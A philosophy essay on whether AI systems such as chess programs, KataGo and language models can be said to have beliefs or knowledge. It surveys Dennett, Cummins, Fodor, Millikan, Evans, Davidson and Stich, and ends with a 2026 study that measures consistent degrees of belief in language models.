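For a narrow system, step 2 is the weakest, because many different internal models fit its performance and some of them are shortcuts that nobody would call a grasp of the subject. For a general system, step 2 is more plausible, at least for interpretations. Step 3 is then the weakest, because people such as Dennett and Searle disagree about what counts as grasping a subject. On most accounts, knowing something requires believing it, so their disagreement is largely about belief.

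### Belief as a pattern in what a system does

Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." Bringing the queen out early is usually bad chess, because the opponent can gain time by attacking it with less valuable pieces. The remark was useful, since anyone who heard it could plan to chase the queen. But nothing in the program corresponded to the sentence "I should get my queen out early".

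According to Dennett, to believe something is to be a system whose best, most predictive interpretation includes that belief. He calls this interpretationism, but reluctantly, because he also thinks beliefs are objective. To show how both could be true, he imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. A Martian and an Earthling listen as Mrs Gardner answers the telephone. The caller is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop outside with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian predicts the same thing by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way, and can't understand how the Earthling made the prediction with so little information. The Martian has missed a real pattern, which exists whether or not anyone uses it.

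On this account a thermostat has beliefs, although they have very little content. Dennett is also willing to say that a chess computer won't take your knight because it knows it would then lose its rook. The remark about the queen passes his test too, provided it belongs to the most predictive interpretation of the program.

Other interpretations also predict that the program will bring its queen out early. It might "think" that it should bring out its most valuable piece early. We could test this by removing its queen before the game. If it then brings out a rook early, the remark about the queen was too specific. Dennett can accept this result because his test covers what the program would do as well as what it has done.

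McCarthy's definition depends more on what happens inside the machine. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, he writes B(s, p) for the claim that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. For his thermostat, B is a list that pairs three states with three sentences. He doubts that anyone could write a single formula for B that works for every machine in every world, so he defines belief by giving conditions that a good B should meet, such as consistency and roughly rational action. He calls this definition second-order because it sets conditions on B, and structural because it refers to the machine's states. Those states matter when one state of mind hides another, as when someone thinks you are thick-headed but is too polite to say so.

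A belief ascribed to a machine is worded in the describer's language. McCarthy sees no need to say that a thermostat understands "too cold", because the structure of that phrase is part of our language, not the thermostat's. He would probably approve of the remark about the chess program's queen as a way to find a fault, since a programmer can diagnose an error as a false belief and then search the code only for what causes that belief. But on his definition, a machine believes something only if all the reasonably good ascriptions agree. Suppose an equally good ascription is that the program believes aggressive moves are best. The queen may have the only aggressive moves early in a game, so this ascription also predicts that the queen will come out, even though it includes no general belief about queens.

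### Following a rule without believing it

In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) asks what inside the machine could make the remark about the queen true. He describes several ways a program could keep bringing its queen out early without storing a goal to do so.

A chess program might bring its queen out early because it considers its least valuable pieces first and turns to the others only if it finds no acceptable move. If its standard for an acceptable move favours aggression, which suits the later stages of a game, few opening moves will meet it and the program will reach the queen too soon. Or the program might use weak tactics to fight for the centre of the board, and good opponents might respond in ways that leave the queen as the only piece able to protect its knights. In that case, Cummins points out, the early queen is really the opponent's goal. He compares the program to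 directions that give only when to turn left or right and how many houses to count. The directions lead to his house, but nobody can work out where it is without the streets or a map.

Even if the program contains an explicit instruction to move the queen early in the game, Cummins denies that it believes the rule. It follows the rule much as a rubber band follows the rule "if pulled, stretch". The programmer believed that the queen should come out early, but the program has only a disposition to move it early. He contrasts this with the program's record of where the pieces are, which it uses to choose its moves and updates after each one. For Cummins, a belief has to be available as a premise in reasoning and open to correction by evidence.

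A thermostat's switching rule clearly fails these conditions. Its temperature reading changes with the evidence, but it directly controls one switch and never serves as a premise for anything else.

Cummins also compares two ways of repairing appliances. An expert may follow the rule "if it doesn't start, find out whether it is plugged in". A beginner may instead believe that an appliance won't start unless it is plugged in, and infer that the plug is worth checking. The expert will be quicker, and the two will make different kinds of mistakes. But the beginner can also infer from the same belief that unplugging a saw will keep it from starting while they change the blade, and the expert's rule doesn't help with that.

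Such differences show up in behaviour, so Dennett need not ignore them. A program that believed its queen rule could give it up after a series of defeats, or use it to predict the moves of a similar program. Dennett and Cummins are therefore most likely to disagree about narrow systems, which have very few uses for any piece of information.

### The frog and the vending machine

Cummins assumes that some states represent things. Jerry Fodor, Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan tried to explain why a state represents one thing and not another, and all three had to account for the frog. In 1959, Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported that some nerve fibres from a frog's eye respond to small dark objects moving across its view. Frogs snap at such objects, whether they are flies or pellets. The frog is wrong about the pellet if its inner state means "fly" or "food", but right if the state means "small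 dark moving thing".

Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains Dretske's 1981 view that a state carries the information that something is so only if that thing has a probability of 1, given the state and some background conditions. Suppose a frog enters a certain state when a small dark thing moves over its pond, and 990 of every 1,000 such things are flies and the rest are drifting seeds. The state makes a fly only 99% likely, so it doesn't carry the information that a fly is there. At a pond without seeds, the same state would carry that information. Other philosophers require only that the state make something more likely. But the frog's state makes flies, insects, food and perhaps warm weather more likely, so this weaker requirement doesn't settle which of them the state represents.

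Millikan holds that a state's purpose determines what it means. Natural selection preserved the frog's snapping because it fed the frog's ancestors often enough, so on her view the state means food and responding to the pellet is a mistake. Fodor objected that natural selection can't make such fine distinctions. If nearly all the small dark moving things around those ancestors were flies, frogs that aimed at flies would have eaten as well as frogs that aimed at small dark moving things. On his own theory, a state means the thing that its other causes depend on. Flies trigger the frog's state only because they are small, dark and moving, so the state means small dark moving things.

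Philosophers have disagreed for decades about what the frog's state represents, partly because the frog does so little. If it also hunted flies by their buzz, spat out pellets and learned to ignore the person rolling them, "small dark moving thing" would be a poor interpretation of its state. This example applies the narrowing thesis about interpretations to an animal.

*Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) gives a similar example with a machine. An American drinks machine enters a state, Q, when it accepts a quarter. Someone moves it to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight, size and metal as a quarter. Before the move, state Q meant that a quarter had arrived, and a quarter-balboa would have fooled the machine. Now quarter-balboas are the right coins and quarters fool it, although nothing has changed except what its owners want it to detect.

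Many philosophers conclude that the internal states of a limited system have only derived meaning. On this view, a chess computer's states are about the board only because we use the computer as a tool or toy, just as a sentence in an encyclopedia is about something only because people use it that way. Dennett and Haugeland call this a persuasive theme rather than an argument, and recommend denying that our own mental states have a special, original kind of meaning.

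All three representational theories make it hard for a thermostat to have beliefs. Fodor thought that a device didn't need representations if it responded to a property, such as temperature, through a simple law of nature. In his later work, Dretske required that a state control movement because of what the creature had learned, but an engineer arranged the thermostat's connections in advance. Millikan can say that the thermostat's state is a sign of the temperature, because signalling it is the state's purpose, but she requires much more of a belief. None of the three would attribute a belief about early queens to a program that has no state whose function is to represent them. For Fodor, the remark about early queens could be true only in a derivative sense.

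A Go program that learned by playing against itself meets Dretske's and Millikan's standards better than a hand-written chess program does. Training strengthens the internal values that help it win, which is much like the learning or selection those standards require.

### Beliefs that need other beliefs

In the early 1980s Gareth Evans proposed that anyone who can think that a is F can also think that a is G, for every property G that they have an idea of. Someone who can think that John is tall and that Mary is kind must also be able to think that John is kind. Evans called this the generality constraint, and he allowed exceptions for combinations that make no sense.

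The thermostat passes this test too easily. It has only three possible beliefs, all about one room, and it can have any of them. But nothing suggests that its states have separate parts for the room and for the cold, so there may be nothing to combine. A chess program does much better. Six kinds of piece, two colours and 64 squares make 768 possible facts such as "there is a white knight on f3", and a normal program can represent any of them. Othello-GPT seems to do something similar, since its moves made sense even on altered boards that no legal game could reach.

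An instruction to move the queen early, by contrast, doesn't let the program consider whether its rook, or its opponent's queen, should come out early. If the program has only this instruction, it doesn't meet Evans's condition for having a thought about moving the queen early, though it may well meet the condition for thoughts about where the pieces are. His constraint therefore allows a system to have real thoughts about a very small subject, as long as it can freely recombine their parts.

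Donald Davidson was much stricter. He discussed a dog that chases a cat, sees it run towards an oak and barks up at the branches. It seems natural to say that the dog believes the cat went up the oak. But if the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, Davidson asked, does the dog believe that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? He thought that a creature needs many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and that they burn, before it can believe anything about a particular tree. He also thought that believers must understand that they can be wrong, and that this requires language. By this standard, thermostats and chess programs believe nothing, but neither do dogs or babies, which is a good reason to think that the standard is too strict.

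Stich agrees that beliefs depend on other beliefs, but he draws a milder conclusion. In *A Content Theory of Belief*, he discusses Mrs T, who gradually lost her memory. Before her illness, she clearly believed that President McKinley had been assassinated. By the end, she could still say so but didn't know whether he was dead, and she clearly no longer believed it. Her belief gradually became less like ours, and there was no moment when it stopped.

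Stich proposes that to say someone believes something is to say that they are in a state similar to the one we would normally express with those words. How similar it has to be depends on the conversation. He imagines the producers of a quiz show choosing the final question for a child, Alice. If they want a question she will get wrong, they shouldn't ask what E equals in Einstein's equation, because she knows that E = mc². But if they needed someone to solve a physics problem, they would say she doesn't know that E = mc².

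Similarly, two players preparing to beat the chess program can truly say that it thinks it should get its queen out early. The same sentence would mislead someone who asked whether the program could teach openings. A plumber may have good reason to say that a thermostat believes the room is cold, although for most other purposes the thermostat's state is too unlike a human belief to be called one.

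Eric Schwitzgebel also allows for cases in between. On his view, believing something means having most of the dispositions that typically go with it. Suppose a man has read that a bridge is closed. He says so when asked, but keeps driving towards the bridge in the mornings. Schwitzgebel thinks that neither "he believes it is closed" nor "he doesn't believe it" is quite right, and that we should simply describe which of the usual dispositions the man has. Curry (2018) defends a related view in *How Beliefs Are Like Colors*, on which believing is a pattern of dispositions to act, react, think and feel. The chess program is a reasonable example of in-between belief, because it is disposed to act as if its queen should come out early, but not to recommend this to anyone or to be surprised when the plan fails. The thermostat seems to have too few of the usual dispositions to count even as an in-between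 case.

### Competence without comprehension

In his later work Dennett often wrote about "competence without comprehension", which means doing something well without understanding why it works. Termites build elaborate mounds, although no termite has a plan of one. Before electronic computers, a "computer" was a person who did calculations and had to understand arithmetic. Alan Turing showed that a machine could do the same calculations in steps so simple that they require no understanding of numbers. In another of Dennett's examples, human lift operators followed rules about which floors to stop at and could understand the reasons for them. The automatic controllers that replaced them follow similar rules, but only their designers ever considered the reasons.

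This may seem inconsistent with *True Believers*. If being predictable as a rational agent is enough for belief, it's hard to say what a competent and predictable machine lacks. Dennett answers that comprehension comes in degrees and consists of further competences. People who understand a rule can usually explain it, notice when it no longer applies, and change it. The chess program can't notice that its habit with the queen keeps losing games. On this view, comprehension requires a range of competences, so we should expect a narrow system to have little of it even in the one subject where it is highly competent.

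### Describing a Go program with a blind spot

KataGo can beat the best professionals but badly misjudges groups that form a ring. There are at least five ways to describe a narrow system like this:

| Description | What it implies about KataGo | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge of a small subject | It knows Go, and rings are occasional slips | New adversaries keep beating the retrained versions |
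| Belief-like states with unspecific content | It has a state that we loosely translate as "this group is safe" | Whether it is wrong about rings depends on the translation |
| Knowing how without knowing that | It has a skill that fails in some positions | It also stores and uses facts about the board |
| Partial knowledge | It knows a lot about which groups are safe | Someone has to say which part it knows |
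| No knowledge | It is a tool, and the ring is an engineering fault | This makes its play harder to describe and predict |

Narrowing the subject after a failure is a poor way to defend the claim that a system has full knowledge of it, because this could protect any system from any failure. We could say that KataGo knows everything about Go without rings, but nobody would have drawn the boundary there before seeing its defeats.

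The second description raises the same problem as the frog. KataGo's state might mean "this group is safe", or it might mean "this group looks like groups that usually survive". The program is mistaken about a ring on the first reading but right on the second, since most groups that look like that do survive. Millikan's approach supports the first reading if training strengthened the state because groups that really were safe helped KataGo to win. But rings were so rare in training that the two meanings nearly always applied to the same groups, so Fodor's objection applies here too.

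English also makes such states look more definite than they are. In a joke of Dennett's, a customer asks for baked beans and the waiter replies, "How many?" The customer had no exact number in mind, and the state we have to translate as either "safe" or "looks safe" may be similarly imprecise.

Gilbert Ryle introduced the distinction between knowing how and knowing that. Someone can know how to ride a bicycle without being able to state any facts about balance, and doesn't lose the skill by falling off on ice. Knowing how describes KataGo's play well. It is a less suitable description of the record of stones and captures that the play depends on, because that record has many uses within the game and changes with each move. Cummins wouldn't call the rules that KataGo executes knowledge of any kind, but he should accept that KataGo represents the board.

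Partial knowledge is probably the best overall description, provided that whoever uses it says where the knowledge fails. A player who hears that KataGo judges ordinary groups very well but circular ones badly can win by building a ring. The same player would have no reason to try this after hearing only that KataGo knows which groups are safe, and calling KataGo a mere tool wouldn't help either.

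### Whether language models are general enough

General-purpose language models have a much wider range than KataGo. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that models like ChatGPT have beliefs, knowledge, wants and intentions. They start from ordinary observations, such as the fact that a model answers questions, which normally takes knowledge, and knowledge involves belief. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) describes this as a broad defence of "inflationism", the view that language models have minds in at least some respects, and notes that it takes no position on whether they are conscious. One difficulty is that a speaking clock also answers a question. The argument is much stronger for a system that answers all kinds of questions, so it depends on the system's range more than its first step suggests.

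*Deflating Deflationism* considers two common arguments against inflationism. One is that a model's apparent abilities break down in unfamiliar cases, and the other is that its answers can be explained by how it came to produce them, without mentioning a mind. The essay concludes that neither argument is decisive and that both tend to beg the question. Murray Shanahan makes the second kind of argument when he says that asking a model who first walked on the Moon is really asking which words are likely to come next in human writing. This is a fair description of the basic training task. But Othello-GPT's only task was to predict moves, and it did so partly by keeping track of the board, so a system that predicts words might also do so partly by keeping track of facts.

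Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious than Cappelen and Dever. They argue that language models satisfy five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation. The models' internal states carry information about the world, affect what the models write, support familiar kinds of reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and result from a selection process. To have beliefs and wants, though, a model must also behave stably enough that the best explanation of its behaviour is that it is pursuing goals. In 2024 they considered the evidence from models playing games suggestive but not decisive.

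Some expectations that come with words like "want" may not suit a new kind of system. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, an essay from the GPT-4 era, recommends treating language models as agents because this explains their behaviour better than their design or physics does. A reader replied that nobody expects a thermostat to make long-term plans just because it "wants" the room warm. In effect, we take different intentional stances towards thermostats and people, and we would have to learn what a suitable stance towards language models predicts.

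Looking inside the models might help. Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards for deciding whether an internal state is belief-like. The state should be accurate, cohere with related states, work the same way across subjects, and affect what the model does. A thermostat meets the third standard trivially, because it has only one subject. Chalmers has suggested a more ambitious project, propositional interpretability, in which researchers would log what an AI system believes, wants and considers likely at each moment. This would require a theory of what gives the system's internal states their content, so the problems about frogs and unrestricted mappings would return.

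In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) looked instead for stability in the models' outputs. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas and had them judge whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment would give the higher result. For each case, a model answered 16 separate prompts. Three were different ways of asking how likely something was, and thirteen were requests for a decision.

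Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. For example, one Werewolf prompt might tell the model to accuse a player if the chance that he is the werewolf is above one-third. Another might say that missing the werewolf is twice as bad as accusing an innocent player. A third might offer a bet that wins two points if he is the werewolf and loses one if he isn't. Someone who cares only about the average result should accuse or bet in all three whenever the chance is above one-third.

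Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers to a case with a single number, z, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For decisions, they used the formula

logit(chance of "yes") = α + β × logit(z),

where logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x), and α and β are fixed for each prompt. If α is 1.4 and β is 2, for example, the model says "yes" about 20% of the time when z is 0.2, 50% when z is 0.33, and 80% when z is 0.5. A larger β makes the change from "no" to "yes" sharper. They required β to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Without restrictions of this sort, one number could encode any set of answers at all, just as an unrestricted mapping can find any algorithm in a network.

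To test the formula, they worked out z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. They scored the predictions by how often they ranked cases correctly, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker ones scored much lower. For the best models, the method remained accurate when they fitted it on two areas and applied it to the third. The answer to a single question about probability had more than 90% of the predictive value of all the other answers together. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently, but this difference largely disappeared in the strongest models.

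This is quite good evidence for the stability that Goldstein and Levinstein wanted. It resembles the case for thirst as a single inner state in rats, because one quantity accounts for many kinds of response. But a system can be coherent in only one area. A simple calculator could turn a patient's details into one number for the risk of kidney disease, and a few rules could turn that number into 16 consistent answers, but the calculator couldn't play Werewolf. The transfer between areas is therefore more informative about the models than their high scores within each one.

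The experiment also leaves more than one interpretation open. Smolin and Wilder found that using two numbers instead of one didn't improve the predictions, which counts against some more complicated interpretations. But z might stand for the probability that a player is the werewolf, or for how strongly someone reading the same transcript would suspect him. These usually go together, and the formula is the same for both. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

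Some of the weaker models' low scores may be failures of performance. Llama 3.1 70B, one of these models, gave usable answers to all 16 prompts in only 63% of the Werewolf cases, and the analysis left out the other cases. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even weaker models have something like degrees of belief, but don't hold them as probabilities or convert them consistently into decisions.

It's also unclear what exactly has the belief. In one experiment, two models reasoned about each case five times and gave a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. So a model may hold one view of the werewolf in one conversation and a different view in another, even though both use the same weights. The reasoning contained no new evidence about the case, so these changes don't show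 that the models revise their beliefs well.

The language models of 2026 are clearly general compared with a Go program or a protein predictor, because their tasks are more numerous and varied. This generality helps most with interpretation. Someone who wanted to reinterpret a model's statements about kidneys as being about something else would have to make the new reading fit everything it says about blood, dialysis and transplants, as well as its decisions about patients. If the model also works with images and operates other programs, the reading would have to fit those uses too. Generality helps much less with identifying mechanisms, because the models are so large that many different arrangements of their parts could produce the same answers. Their planning needs separate tests, since each of Smolin and Wilder's problems ended after one decision, and the theorem about general agents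 requires competence at long sequences of goals.

The models also come much closer than earlier machines to meeting the stricter conditions on belief. They can combine ideas as Evans required, use a statement as a premise in an argument, as Cummins required, and discuss whether they are wrong, which Davidson thought took language. But training first selected their internal states for predicting what people write, and often later for giving answers that people or other systems rated highly. True statements usually meet both goals, just as small dark moving things are usually flies. To find out whether a model's states track the facts or what people tend to say about them, we need questions that most people answer confidently but wrongly.
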